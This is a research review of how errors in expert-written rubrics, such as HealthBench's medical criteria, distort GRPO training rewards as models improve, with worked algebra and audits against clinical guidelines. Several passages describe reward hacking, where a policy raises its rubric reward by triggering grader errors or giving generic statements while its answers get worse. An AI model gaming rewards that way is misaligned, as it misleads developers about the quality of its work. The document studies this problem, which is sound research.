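# Errors in expert-written rubrics as a training signal for highly capable AI models

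## How an expert-written rubric becomes a reward, and how a criterion can be faulty

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking a piece of work, each worth a stated number of points. The idea comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how developers of large language models adopted it, first to evaluate models' answers and later to train the models.

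Training with rubrics is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a number (its reward), and the training procedure makes answers like the high-reward ones more probable. Software can calculate the reward for a mathematics problem by comparing the result with a known solution, or for a computer program by running tests. For advice to a patient or a legal memo, which software can't check this way, developers ask experts to write a rubric listing what a good answer contains, and a second language model checks the answer against it.

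Experts sometimes make mistakes in their rubrics. These may matter little while a model still misses much of what a good answer contains, because most of the points it can gain are for real improvements. But a highly capable model already meets most of the sound criteria, so the remaining reward differences between its answers may come largely from criteria that are wrong, out of date or in dispute. Further training would then push it toward the experts' errors.

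Much of the evidence on this comes from two medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). HealthBench Professional, from 2026, uses chats with real clinicians. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan in *JHealthBench-L*, had physicians review the rubrics line by line, and published a record of the defects they found in the original criteria.

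### From criteria to a reward

One of those conversations ends with a user asking whether to call an air ambulance for a patient with severe chest pain, sweating and falling blood pressure. To use this question for training, an expert first writes the criteria, assigning positive points to desirable content and negative points to errors and risks. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of finance and law tasks, experts could give each criterion any whole number of points from −10 to 10 except zero, and each criterion had to test exactly one thing. A negative criterion there might take points from an answer that discusses an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

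The policy (the model being trained) then writes several answers to the same prompt. The answers differ because the model draws its words at random from a probability distribution.

A grader, usually another language model, then applies the rubric to the answer. HealthBench's grading prompt, which Hisada and colleagues reproduce, gives the grader the conversation, the answer and a single criterion with its points, and the grader returns a short explanation and a yes or no. The answer must satisfy every part of the criterion, but it need not cover every item in a list introduced by "such as". For a negative criterion, which describes a fault, the grader still reports only whether the description fits, so an answer without the fault gets a "no".

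The verdicts then become one number. Write s for the points of a criterion, and z for the verdict, 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = (sum of s × z over all criteria) / (sum of s over the positive criteria).

An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1, and an answer with enough penalties can score below zero. HealthBench scores each conversation by this formula, and *CoCA* (2026) uses it as a training reward.

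The last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each answer against the others in its group:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The first four criteria in the example below are invented. The fifth comes from HealthBench, whose rubric for the chest-pain question subtracts 8 points from an answer that "instructs the user on what to do when emergency services are arriving".

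| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance at once | +10 | met | met | met | met |
| Tells the user not to drive the patient | +7 | met | met | met | not met |
| Leaves the choice of air or road to the dispatcher | +5 | met | met | not met | met |
| Is short enough to read in an emergency | +3 | met | met | met | not met |
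| Says what to do when emergency services are arriving | −8 | not met | met | not met | not met |
| Points earned, out of 25 | | 25 | 17 | 20 | 15 |
| Reward R | | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Standardized score A | | +1.53 | −0.60 | +0.20 | −1.13 |

The mean reward is 0.77 and the standard deviation is 0.15. Answer 2 includes everything in answer 1, plus advice on keeping the patient safe and staying on the line, but its reward is below average. The physicians who worked with Hisada and colleagues considered the minus sign a mistake and changed the points to +8. That correction moves answer 2 from third place to first. The maximum becomes 33, the rewards become 0.76, 1.00, 0.61 and 0.45, and the standardized scores become +0.26, +1.47, −0.49 and −1.24.

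GRPO makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. In the version given in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a clip limits how much one update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and a penalty keeps the policy near a reference model. Because the score applies to the whole answer, with the wrong sign the update also lowers the probability of the sentence in answer 2 that tells the user to call an ambulance. *CriPO* (2026) treats this as a general weakness of adding criteria into one number, since an answer that scores badly for other reasons can still contain useful behavior.

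*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that if all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage A is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a group whose rewards barely differ as much weight as one whose rewards differ widely. *CoCA* omits the division for that reason, following a variant named Dr. GRPO.

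*CoCA* and others build on the training recipe in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 16 sampled answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. For most of their rubrics, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labeling each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and divided the score by the sum of all the weights. In another variant, which did best overall, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

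Gunjal and colleagues also tested physician-written rubrics in a smaller comparison, using HealthBench prompts and the single-mark variant. The policy trained on them scored 34.8% on held-out HealthBench conversations, compared with 35.9% for model-written rubrics based on reference answers and 23.9% when the grader marked without a rubric. Rubrics therefore helped substantially, but expert authorship added no measurable benefit. However, a policy scoring about 35% has yet to meet most of the sound criteria, and the worry about faulty criteria concerns policies that score near the top.

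### Where the signal can go wrong

A criterion is sound if a better answer is more likely to meet it (or, where the points are negative, more likely to avoid it). The reward can depart from answer quality in six ways:

- A criterion is factually wrong. A user asks whether an unknown herbal mix definitely cures migraines, and a HealthBench criterion gives 2 points for a concise answer that it can.
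- A criterion was right and is outdated. A rubric still gives points for the blood-pressure stages in a guideline that the medical society has since revised.
- A criterion is contested. One physician gives points for suggesting caffeine to a drowsy breastfeeding mother, and another takes points away for it.
- A criterion demands something the task does not call for. The illustration in Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, is a haiku about winter that needs five academic citations for full marks.
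- A criterion is missing. A user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet, and no criterion separates totals that update from totals that do not, an example from *RubricCraft* (2026).
- The grader errs on a sound criterion. The criterion requires a dose, the answer gives none, and the grader marks it as met.

A criterion is faulty if it is factually wrong, outdated or beyond the task. Contested criteria form a separate class because nobody can say in advance which side is mistaken. In one HealthBench conversation about postpartum depression, a breastfeeding user who takes sertraline asks when to take her dose so that she feels less groggy. HealthBench had merged several physicians' lists into one rubric of 21 criteria. One criterion gave 7 points for suggesting a split or skipped dose if fatigue builds up. Another took away 10 for recommending such a change without first advising her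 to consult her psychiatrist, so an answer could gain 7 and lose 10 for the same advice. A third took away 8 for saying that changes in timing always require a visit to a provider.

Hisada and colleagues settled the dose question by making the 7-point criterion negative, after a reviewer cited the risk of withdrawal and relapse. They settled the caffeine question by specifying that about 200 to 300 mg a day has little effect on breast milk. The two physicians may have had different amounts in mind. In a rubric on leg cramps, reviewers questioned the evidence for a criterion that gave 5 points for naming low calcium, magnesium or potassium as a cause, and the team kept the criterion with a note, without resolving the doubt.

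Real defects do not always fit into one class. One criterion worth −7 reads, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." Another gives 5 points if the response has no factually incorrect information. A reviewer called it impossible to judge, and the same sentence appears in eight of the 79 rubrics. A grader can hardly avoid errors on either criterion. In the leg-cramp rubric, a response gained 9 points for including a piece of advice and lost 9 for omitting it, so a sound criterion counted double.

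The faults a reviewer finds depend on what the reviewer knows. Aich and colleagues derived nine kinds of rubric failure from experts' comments on 85 rubrics. Their list includes missing, redundant and overly strict criteria, and weights that put more of the score on minor points. It has no separate category for outdated or contested criteria, and a false claim would fit only under "misaligned", which includes incorrect assumptions. Anyone who reads a rubric beside its prompt can see that a haiku shouldn't be graded on citations, but recognizing an outdated treatment threshold takes a clinician or a current guideline.

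A missing criterion leaves a real difference between two answers unrewarded. Unlike the other faults, it never creates a reward difference. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this problem from grader error, since a rubric may leave out things that matter even when the grader applies every criterion correctly. The policy can then raise its reward while its answers get worse.

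It also matters whether an error repeats. A faulty criterion is persistent noise because it favors the same kind of answer every time the prompt comes up. Some grader errors vary from one grading to the next. When Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers twice against identical criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. Other grader errors follow a pattern in the answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "vacuous credit" when a grader credits a criterion although the answer lacks the required evidence. Gupta and Joshi class errors that depend on a property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, as systematic, and note that a policy can learn to trigger them. Such errors can mislead training as consistently as a faulty criterion.

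### The claim under test

The suspicion about strong models has two versions that are easy to confuse. The failure version is that when a strong policy's answer loses points on a criterion, that criterion is usually faulty or contested. The reward-difference version is that when a strong policy answers the same prompt several times, most of the difference in reward between its answers comes from faulty or contested criteria. Only the reward-difference version describes what GRPO learns from.

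A little algebra shows why they can diverge. An answer's distance from the group mean is a sum with one term for each criterion:

R − mean = sum over criteria of s × (z − m) / S,

where m is the share of the group's answers that meet the criterion and S is the sum of the positive points. If all the answers meet a criterion, or all miss it, then z equals m for each of them and the term vanishes.

Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to the same prompt. All 16 miss an outdated criterion, and eight of them also miss a sound one. Two thirds of the failures (16 of 24) are on the outdated criterion, but the answers' rewards differ only because of the sound one. If instead all 16 miss a difficult but sound criterion and eight miss a contested one, most of the failures are legitimate, but the training signal comes entirely from the contested criterion.

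Hisada and colleagues report a real case of the first pattern. A HealthBench rubric for another chest-pain conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, gives 9 points for advice to call the Brazilian emergency numbers. When the conversation is simply translated into Japanese, that criterion is wrong for the user. Eighteen models wrote three answers each, and none of the 54 answers met it. After the researchers changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 did. Every model had lost the 9 points on all three of its answers, so the criterion added many failures without distinguishing between any model's answers. *CriPO* calls criteria that no sampled answer meets "unexplored", notes that they carry no learning signal, and finds that they persist during training.

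If the policy has already learned to meet a faulty criterion every time, neither count includes that criterion, even though the model has learned the bad habit. Grader errors further complicate the reward-difference version. If the sound criteria no longer separate a strong model's answers, the remaining differences in reward could come mainly from a grader's inconsistent verdicts rather than from the experts' mistakes.

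Audits of criteria show how common the faults are. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared the criteria of HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines and sorted them into supported, contradicted, not covered, without consensus and non-clinical. A contradiction suggests a wrong or outdated criterion, and a lack of consensus suggests a contested one. Non-clinical criteria, such as those on formatting, could not be compared with any guideline, so this kind of check can miss a demand that the task never called for. An audit also does not separate the criteria that strong models always meet, never meet or only sometimes meet, so it cannot by itself confirm either version.

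Having physicians independently grade the same answers provides evidence on contested verdicts and on how far a grader's mistakes exceed ordinary disagreement among doctors. Failure audits, in which experts review only the items that strong models got wrong, test the failure version directly. But if reviewers find fault with half of the missed criteria, that figure means little unless the criteria the models met are reviewed with the same suspicion. A failure audit with one answer per prompt also can't show differences within a group.

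To test the reward-difference version, researchers would need several answers per prompt from one strong policy, a verdict on each answer for each criterion, and an expert's opinion of every criterion that some answers meet and others don't. Arithmetic can replace part of this work by showing how large the faulty share becomes under assumed rates, but the rates have to come from data. In training experiments with deliberately wrong labels, the experimenter knows exactly how much of the reward is wrong and measures how much worse the policy becomes, which gives evidence about whether a large faulty share would do harm.

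## Why faulty criteria weigh more as the model improves

A simplified rubric shows why faulty criteria weigh more as the policy improves, and how good the policy must be before this happens. Every criterion is worth the same number of points, and the verdicts on an answer are independent across criteria. A share e of the criteria is faulty. The policy meets each sound criterion with probability p and each faulty one with probability q.

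As the policy improves, p rises while e and q stay the same. It is safe to hold e fixed because the experts wrote the rubric before training began, but holding q fixed assumes that the policy meets a faulty criterion by accident, for instance by mentioning an outdated threshold in 30% of its answers, and that getting better at medicine doesn't change how often it does so.

### Failures and reward differences

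Take a rubric of 100 criteria, 3 of them faulty, with q = 0.3. An average answer misses 2.1 of the faulty criteria however capable the policy is. At p = 0.6 it also misses 38.8 of the 97 sound ones, so about 5% of its failures fall on faulty criteria. At p = 0.98 it misses only 1.94 sound criteria, and the faulty share of failures is 52%. In general,

faulty share of failures = e(1−q) / [e(1−q) + (1−e)(1−p)].

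A criterion affects the reward difference between two answers only when it gives them different verdicts. For a sound criterion, this happens with probability 2p(1−p), which is 48% at p = 0.6 and 3.9% at p = 0.98. For a faulty criterion with q = 0.3, the probability stays at 42%. A faulty criterion therefore gives different verdicts slightly less often than a sound one when the policy is weak, but more than ten times as often when the policy is strong. Together, the 97 sound criteria can still affect the reward difference more than the faulty ones do.

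Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the rewards differ in total. A criterion that the policy meets with probability p contributes an amount proportional to p(1−p), and the contributions of independent criteria add up. Therefore

faulty share of reward variance = e·q(1−q) / [e·q(1−q) + (1−e)·p(1−p)].

| Rate p at which the policy meets sound criteria | 60% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
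|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty share of failures, e = 3% | 5% | 18% | 52% | 68% |
| Faulty share of reward variance, e = 3% | 3% | 7% | 25% | 40% |
| Faulty share of failures, e = 10% | 16% | 44% | 80% | 89% |
| Faulty share of reward variance, e = 10% | 9% | 21% | 54% | 70% |

As p rises, faulty criteria account for most failures well before they account for most of the variance in reward. With 3% faulty criteria, they account for most failures once p passes about 0.978, but for most of the variance only above about 0.993, when the policy misses roughly one sound criterion in 150. With 10% faulty criteria, they account for most of the variance above about 0.976. These thresholds are sensitive to e, the fraction of criteria that are faulty, which can only be measured by auditing real rubrics. For any e above zero, the faulty criteria's shares of failures and variance both approach 100% as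 p approaches 1, so a more careful rubric that still has some faulty criteria only delays the problem.

Some policies reach average scores in this range. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on automatically generated medical rubrics. Between training steps 400 and 600, its average reward on those rubrics was 98.0%, as graded by GPT-4o-mini. On a separate set of HealthBench prompts, the same grader credited about 40% of the criteria that a stronger model did not. A policy with a 98% reward can therefore have a much lower true p.

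Chen, Jiang and colleagues found a similar crowding of scores near the top in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), where one model both answers the prompts and writes the rubrics. In about three quarters of the 32,653 groups of eight answers they examined during training, every answer scored at least 0.8. In 24.5% of the groups, all eight rewards were identical, and 95.5% of these ties were at high scores. The average standard deviation within a group fell from 0.073 early in training to 0.064 at the end, a modest decline compared with the simple model's between p = 0.6 and p = 0.98. The rubrics also changed along with the policy, whereas fixed expert rubrics would not.

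### Random grader errors

Grader errors also create differences in reward. Suppose a grader reverses 5% of its verdicts at random, on sound and faulty criteria alike. This adds 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 of variance unrelated to the answer to each verdict. It also multiplies the variance from real differences between answers by (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. The noise stays the same size as the policy improves, so it accounts for a growing share of the variance as the real differences disappear. With e = 3% and q = 0.3 as before, the variance divides as follows.

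| Rate p at which the policy meets sound criteria | 60% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound criteria | 78% | 57% | 23% | 13% |
| Faulty criteria | 2% | 4% | 7.5% | 8% |
| Random grader errors | 20% | 39% | 70% | 79% |

On these numbers the remaining reward differences of a strong policy do come mostly from mistakes, but the mistakes are the grader's.

The 5% is an assumption, and measured rates vary. When Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers twice, 7.3% of the verdicts changed, which corresponds to a random error rate of about 3.8% per grading. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge the same criteria three times. In their larger sample, 1.27% of the verdicts differed from the majority. At that rate, and at p = 0.98, noise accounts for 34% of the variance, sound criteria for 49% and faulty criteria for 16%.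 Repeated grading measures only inconsistency, so these figures leave out mistakes the grader makes every time.

Random errors matter less for training than their share of the variance suggests, because the updates they cause largely cancel. The grader might wrongly credit an answer that mentions the outdated threshold in one group and an answer that omits it in another. A faulty criterion favors the answer with the threshold every time, so its updates add up instead of canceling.

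As a rough illustration, suppose that the grader's random errors move the policy three times as far per update as the faulty criteria do, which is about what variance shares of 70% and 7.5% imply. If the faulty criteria move the policy one unit per update, always in the same direction, they have moved it 100 units after 100 updates. Random movements accumulate only with the square root of their number, so the grader's errors have moved it about 30 units. The sound criteria also push consistently. The noise slows learning, but once it has cancelled, the split between sound and faulty criteria at p = 0.98 is again roughly 75 to 25.

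This argument holds only if the same mistake comes up many times. Yang and colleagues trained for 600 steps, about 1.3 passes through the data, so the policy met most prompts only once or twice. The effect of one expert's mistake about one herbal remedy therefore has few chances to accumulate. Across thousands of prompts, many unrelated mistakes push in different directions and behave much like random noise. But an outdated guideline that shaped fifty rubrics, or a habit that many experts share, keeps pushing the policy the same way. Faulty criteria that resemble one another across prompts should therefore worry developers most.

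Not all grader errors are random, either. In the runs of Yang and colleagues, the training grader often gave credit that the stronger grader refused, but it refused credit that the stronger one gave on at most 3.1% of criteria. *MetaRubric* explains that in GRPO, an answer that omits a required action but receives credit anyway can score as high as or higher than an answer that includes the action. If this happens in group after group, the updates favor generic statements over the specific content the criterion requires.

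### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group's mean score by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the small differences that remain. Suppose eight answers are graded with a rubric of 20 equally weighted criteria. Seven answers meet the same 19 criteria and score 0.95. The eighth also meets the last criterion, which is outdated, and scores 1.00. The mean is 0.956 and the standard deviation is 0.0165, so the eighth answer gets a standardized score of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. The division has made the gap between them 60 times larger. The standardized scores would be exactly the same if the outdated criterion were worth half of the rubric's points.

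*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers per group, standardization keeps only the sign of the reward difference, that is, which answer scored higher. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing all the rewards in a group by the same constant, such as the rubric's maximum score, leaves the standardized scores unchanged.

When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the multiplier is 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the share of right answers. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes that the multiplier grows once p exceeds one half. It equals 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at 0.9 and 10 at 0.99. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when a single answer differs from the rest, the multiplier is nearly 3 for groups of 8 and up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128. Rubric rewards can produce far larger multipliers, because a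 single criterion may be worth a twentieth of the points.

In the simplified rubric with 20 criteria and no grader errors, the typical standard deviation of the rewards is 0.109 for the weak policy (p = 0.6) and 0.036 for the strong one (p = 0.98). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore multiplies reward differences by about 9 for the weak policy and 28 for the strong one, so the same faulty criterion pushes the strong policy about three times as hard. Without the division, the size of that push would stay the same and only its share of the total would rise. Random grader errors at a 5% rate weaken the effect because they make rewards differ even when the answers are alike. The strong policy's multiplier is then only 1.9 times the weak one's.

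The division also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, proves that the error in GRPO's estimated update has a lower bound that grows with the ratio of noise variance to reward variance. In the simplified rubric, reward variance falls about ninefold as p rises from 0.6 to 0.98, so for the same noise this bound rises about ninefold.

The division can also keep random errors from averaging out, because an accidental reward changes the divisor as well as the score. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied policies that predict outcomes partly governed by chance. The policies became overconfident with the division, but without it GRPO's updates were approximately unbiased and the predicted probabilities still matched the actual frequencies. Because these were forecasting tasks, the results show only that noise does not always average out under standardization.

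The amplification has a limit. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, the whole standardized update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the reward gap's size, but a group in which one answer of eight differs still produces only about two thirds of the update of an evenly split group, other things being equal.

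Experiments on the division give mixed results. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing it raised a policy's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% and its creative-writing score from 61.1% to 68.1%. The rewards in that experiment were finely graded and noisy, and the paper attributes the gain to no longer amplifying tiny differences between them. Removing the division had little effect when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

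*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to recommend titles from Reddit threads, a case closer to contested criteria. When the reward for a title is the share of repliers who named it, a title named by one person in 40 can receive the same standardized score as one named by all 40. One run with this reward became unstable after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally when the length of its lists was controlled, and the division used to standardize scores even helped it. Li and colleagues therefore describe the fortyfold amplification as a worst case.

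None of these experiments used expert-written rubrics. Experiments on POW3R are a closer test. This method deliberately enlarges the leftover differences by giving more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. Yang and colleagues found that it scored 27.0% on HealthBench prompts with a stronger grader, against 28.2% for ordinary GRPO. But Yazdani and colleagues found that POW3R did about 0.9 points better on the share of criteria met across four datasets similar to the training data. Both differences are small, and both teams trained each policy once.

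### Reliability when the answers are alike

Psychometrics, the study of mental tests, has long known a version of this problem under the name range restriction. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between the test-takers:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

Suppose students' true scores on an exam have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error has one of 5. Reliability is then 100 / 125, or 0.8. If only students who passed a selective entrance test take the same exam, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 5, reliability falls to 25 / 50, or 0.5. The questions and marking are as good as before, but the students are more alike, so errors of the same size now make up half of the variance in scores.

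Answers from a strong policy are like the selected students. Yazdani and colleagues found that high agreement on single verdicts does not guarantee a stable ranking of answers. When GPT-5.5 graded the same answers repeatedly, about 95% of individual verdicts agreed. But among pairs of answers that the points had separated, only 77.5% kept their order on the medical rubrics, and 63.8% on RaR Science, a set of science rubrics. The answers of their main policy, Qwen3.5-4B, also differed least on RaR Science, where 60% of the pairs had equal rewards.

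They also split each rubric at random into two halves and ranked the same eight answers by each half. On a scale where 100% means the same order and 0% means no relation, agreement between the two rankings was 26.6% for the medical rubrics and 12.4% for RaR Science, with completely tied groups counted as zero. Part of this disagreement is legitimate, since one half may test accuracy and the other clarity, but the low agreement still shows how much the order of similar answers depends on which criteria an expert happened to write.

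The comparison with exams is limited because reliability measures consistency. A question with a wrong answer key gives the same wrong marks every time, so it can raise an exam's reliability while making the exam a worse measure of knowledge. In the simplified rubric with 5% grader errors, 30% of the reward variance at p = 0.98 would reappear if the answers were regraded, and a quarter of that 30% comes from faulty criteria. Regrading cannot reveal a criterion that is consistently wrong, although it does expose an inconsistent grader.

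### When the claim fails

Whether faulty criteria weigh more as the policy improves depends on how often it meets them (q). Suppose 3% of criteria are faulty (e = 3%) and the policy meets 98% of the valid ones (p = 0.98). If it never meets the faulty criteria (q = 0), they account for 61% of the failures but none of the reward variance. Their share of the variance is 7% at q = 0.05 and peaks at 28% at q = 0.5. For outdated criteria, q may often be low, since a policy that knows the current guideline is unlikely to repeat the old one. In that case q would fall as the policy becomes more capable, whereas the simple model holds it fixed.

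However, the policy can learn to meet even a criterion that it rarely meets at first. If it meets the criterion in 1% of its answers, about one in 13 groups of eight contains such an answer, and if the group is otherwise tied, that answer gets the +2.65 calculated above. Reinforcement then raises q. The criterion's contribution to the variance grows until q reaches one half, then shrinks as the error spreads to more of the answers.

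The formulas also assume that all sound criteria are equally easy, but the measurements contradict this. In experiments by Yazdani and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B met roughly two thirds of the medical criteria. If it had met every criterion at that rate, eight answers would all have received the same verdict on about 4% of the criteria, but the measured figure was 60.5%. Evidently, there are many criteria that the model almost always meets or almost always misses.

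The average rate at which a policy meets criteria does not determine the variance in its reward. A policy can average p = 0.98 on the sound criteria by always meeting 98% of them and never meeting the other 2%. The sound criteria then create no reward differences between responses, and if the policy meets each faulty criterion in 30% of responses, the faulty criteria create all the differences. But if the policy always meets the same 30% of the faulty criteria and never meets the rest, they create no differences either. An average score near the top therefore doesn't determine where the training signal comes from.

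The claim is weakest for tasks on which experts can still write sound criteria that the policy meets only some of the time. Suppose that of 100 criteria, 3 are faulty, 5 are sound but hard enough that the policy meets each in half of its answers, and the policy always meets the remaining 92. The hard criteria then supply about two thirds of the variance. With 10 hard criteria, the faulty criteria's share falls to 20%. The claim is strongest when the policy always meets nearly all the sound criteria.

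*RuACT* (2026) tries to restore such demands automatically. When every answer in a group meets a criterion, a model generates narrower versions of it, and the method keeps at most three that some answers meet and others miss. If the new criteria are sound, the reward again distinguishes better answers from worse ones. But this selection rule checks only that a new criterion divides the group, and a faulty criterion may do that just as well.

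Uneven points can strengthen or weaken the claim, since a criterion's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its points. Suppose sound criteria are worth 5 points each, with e = 3%, q = 0.3 and p = 0.98. If faulty criteria are also worth 5 points, they account for 25% of the variance. Their share rises to 46% if they are worth 8 points and falls to 5% if they are worth 2. Estimating the influence of faulty criteria therefore requires their points as well as their number.

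The faulty share is smaller when verdicts on the sound criteria are correlated, as they tend to be because a careful answer often meets several of them at once. In a rubric with 20 sound criteria, a correlation of only 0.1 between every pair makes the variance of their total 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be if they were independent. At p = 0.98 and e = 3%, this lowers the faulty share from 25% to about 10%, provided the faulty criteria remain independent of the rest.

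Experts' errors can also be correlated. If an expert writes the same mistaken belief into two criteria of one rubric, an answer that shares the belief gains twice, and the pair has four times the variance of a single criterion. If all faulty criteria came in such pairs, their share at p = 0.98 would rise from 25% to 40%. Criteria overlap often enough for this to matter. In their science runs, Yang and colleagues removed about half of each rubric's criteria at random and matched each removed criterion with the remaining one whose verdicts were most similar. Among criteria on which the answers differed, the average correlation within these matches was 0.41.

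## Audits of expert-written criteria

Researchers have estimated e, the share of faulty criteria, by comparing criteria with clinical guidelines, having physicians reread them, and asking language models to look for defects. Their estimates range from about 2% to more than half, mostly because the audits looked for different things.

### Criteria compared with guidelines

In *Position*, Shiva Kaul and Anjum Khurshid compared the criteria of HealthBench Professional with guidelines and similar authoritative documents. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first set aside the criteria without medical content, and the researchers checked those by hand. For each remaining criterion, the model looked for a passage in a guideline and counted the criterion as supported only if it could quote one.

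| Result | Criteria | Share of the 985 clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The guideline has nothing on the subject | 67 | 6.8% |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 | 2.8% |
| The guideline notes a lack of consensus or evidence | 9 | 0.9% |
| Not clinical (formatting, asking for context) | 150 | |

The 28 contradicted criteria come closest to a count of wrong or outdated ones, but the number is uncertain. After checking the model's work, Kaul and Khurshid assumed that it had misjudged at most 3% of the criteria, and they lowered the supported share from 89% to 86% to be safe. That is a small change to the supported share, but 3% of 985 criteria is about 30, slightly more than all the contradictions. If every mistake went the same way, the true number of contradicted criteria could be close to zero or close to 58, which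 is 5.9% of all the criteria.

The average also doesn't show how the faults are distributed across conversations. The criteria in HealthBench Professional are spread over 525 conversations, so a typical rubric has only about two. If the 28 contradicted criteria all belong to different conversations, they affect about 5% of conversations and make up about half of the rubric in each. If a strong policy always meets the other half, every difference in reward between its responses to these prompts comes from a criterion that contradicts the guideline. In HealthBench, the median rubric has 11 criteria, so a single faulty one is usually scored alongside about ten others.

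The comparison could not show whether a supported criterion suits its conversation. For example, a guideline may recommend a blood test that the person in the conversation does not need.

Kaul and Khurshid carried out the audit for a different reason, and they consider the high level of support a bad sign. They suspect that clinicians who have to write abstract marking criteria fall back on official documents and leave out what they have learned from patients. In large studies they cite, doctors' adherence to guidelines was only 55% to 60%. The figures are only loosely comparable, since the audit measured whether written criteria have a supporting passage, while the studies measured how often real care follows the recommendations. Doctors may also look things up more carefully when writing rubrics than in a busy clinic. But if Kaul and Khurshid are right, a rubric can agree with the guidelines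 almost everywhere and still miss much of what makes a doctor's advice good.

### When the guideline is the problem

Professional societies often take several years to write a guideline, and they update it infrequently. Kaul and Khurshid illustrate the consequences with the example of a 37-year-old man. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic had put his case to OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions by citing guidelines and other authoritative sources. It recommended a statin based on a 2018 American guideline that focuses on LDL cholesterol. The answer did not take into account the man's result for apolipoprotein B, which reflects the number of harmful particles in the blood. Many researchers consider apolipoprotein B the better measure of risk, and a 2021 guideline gives it equal standing with LDL cholesterol. Kaul and Khurshid criticize the reasoning but leave open whether the treatment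 was right. A criterion that gives points for applying the 2018 thresholds would pass an audit against the 2018 guideline, although a specialist who follows the later literature might object.

They argue from examples like this one and do not measure how fast guidelines or criteria go out of date. Their count of contradictions doesn't show this either, because HealthBench Professional and the audit both date from 2026, so the criteria had little time to age. The same 1,135 criteria would probably contradict more guidelines in 2030. A developer who reuses a rubric for years should therefore expect e to rise, even though it stays fixed during a single training run.

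Guidelines also seldom cover cases in which doctors mistake a drug's side effect for a disease and prescribe another drug to treat it. In another of the paper's cases, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet and was taking five drugs. One of them, diltiazem, had caused the swelling, and another, furosemide, which she took to remove the fluid, had worsened her potassium deficiency. Her physician replaced the diltiazem and lowered the dose of furosemide. OpenEvidence, which described its plan as guideline-directed, raised the furosemide dose. A rubric writer could probably find a passage to support a criterion that rewarded a higher dose of furosemide for swollen feet, but the criterion would be wrong for this patient.

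The opposite mistake is also possible, since an expert can be right where the official document is silent or wrong. Kaul and Khurshid tested this on drug labels, the official descriptions that regulators approve. They built a multiple-choice question from the published case of a 28-year-old woman whose repeated inflammation of the pancreas stopped after her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They gave Gemini the drug's label and asked it to check the proposed answer "ineffective", and it confirmed that wrong answer. When they also attached the case report, it chose the correct answer, "effective, with low certainty". Given the same report and an invented patient whose illness came from alcohol, it correctly answered that the drug would not help. The model reasoned well enough in all three tests, and its answers depended on the documents it was given.

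An audit against guidelines can count an expert's correct but unofficial knowledge as contradicted or unsupported. In some of the 28 contradictions, the clinician may have been right and the guideline out of date, and some of the 881 supported criteria may repeat a guideline's error. Nobody has yet determined which of the 28 are clinician errors.

 Kaul and Khurshid have published their result for each criterion, so a panel of specialists could do it.

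### Physicians rereading the criteria

Hisada and colleagues had physicians read criteria one at a time while adapting the 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. GPT-5.5 drafted a Japanese version of each criterion. A specialist then chose between that draft and a plain translation, or rewrote the criterion. Two physicians who had not prepared the case reviewed the result without knowing where each line came from.

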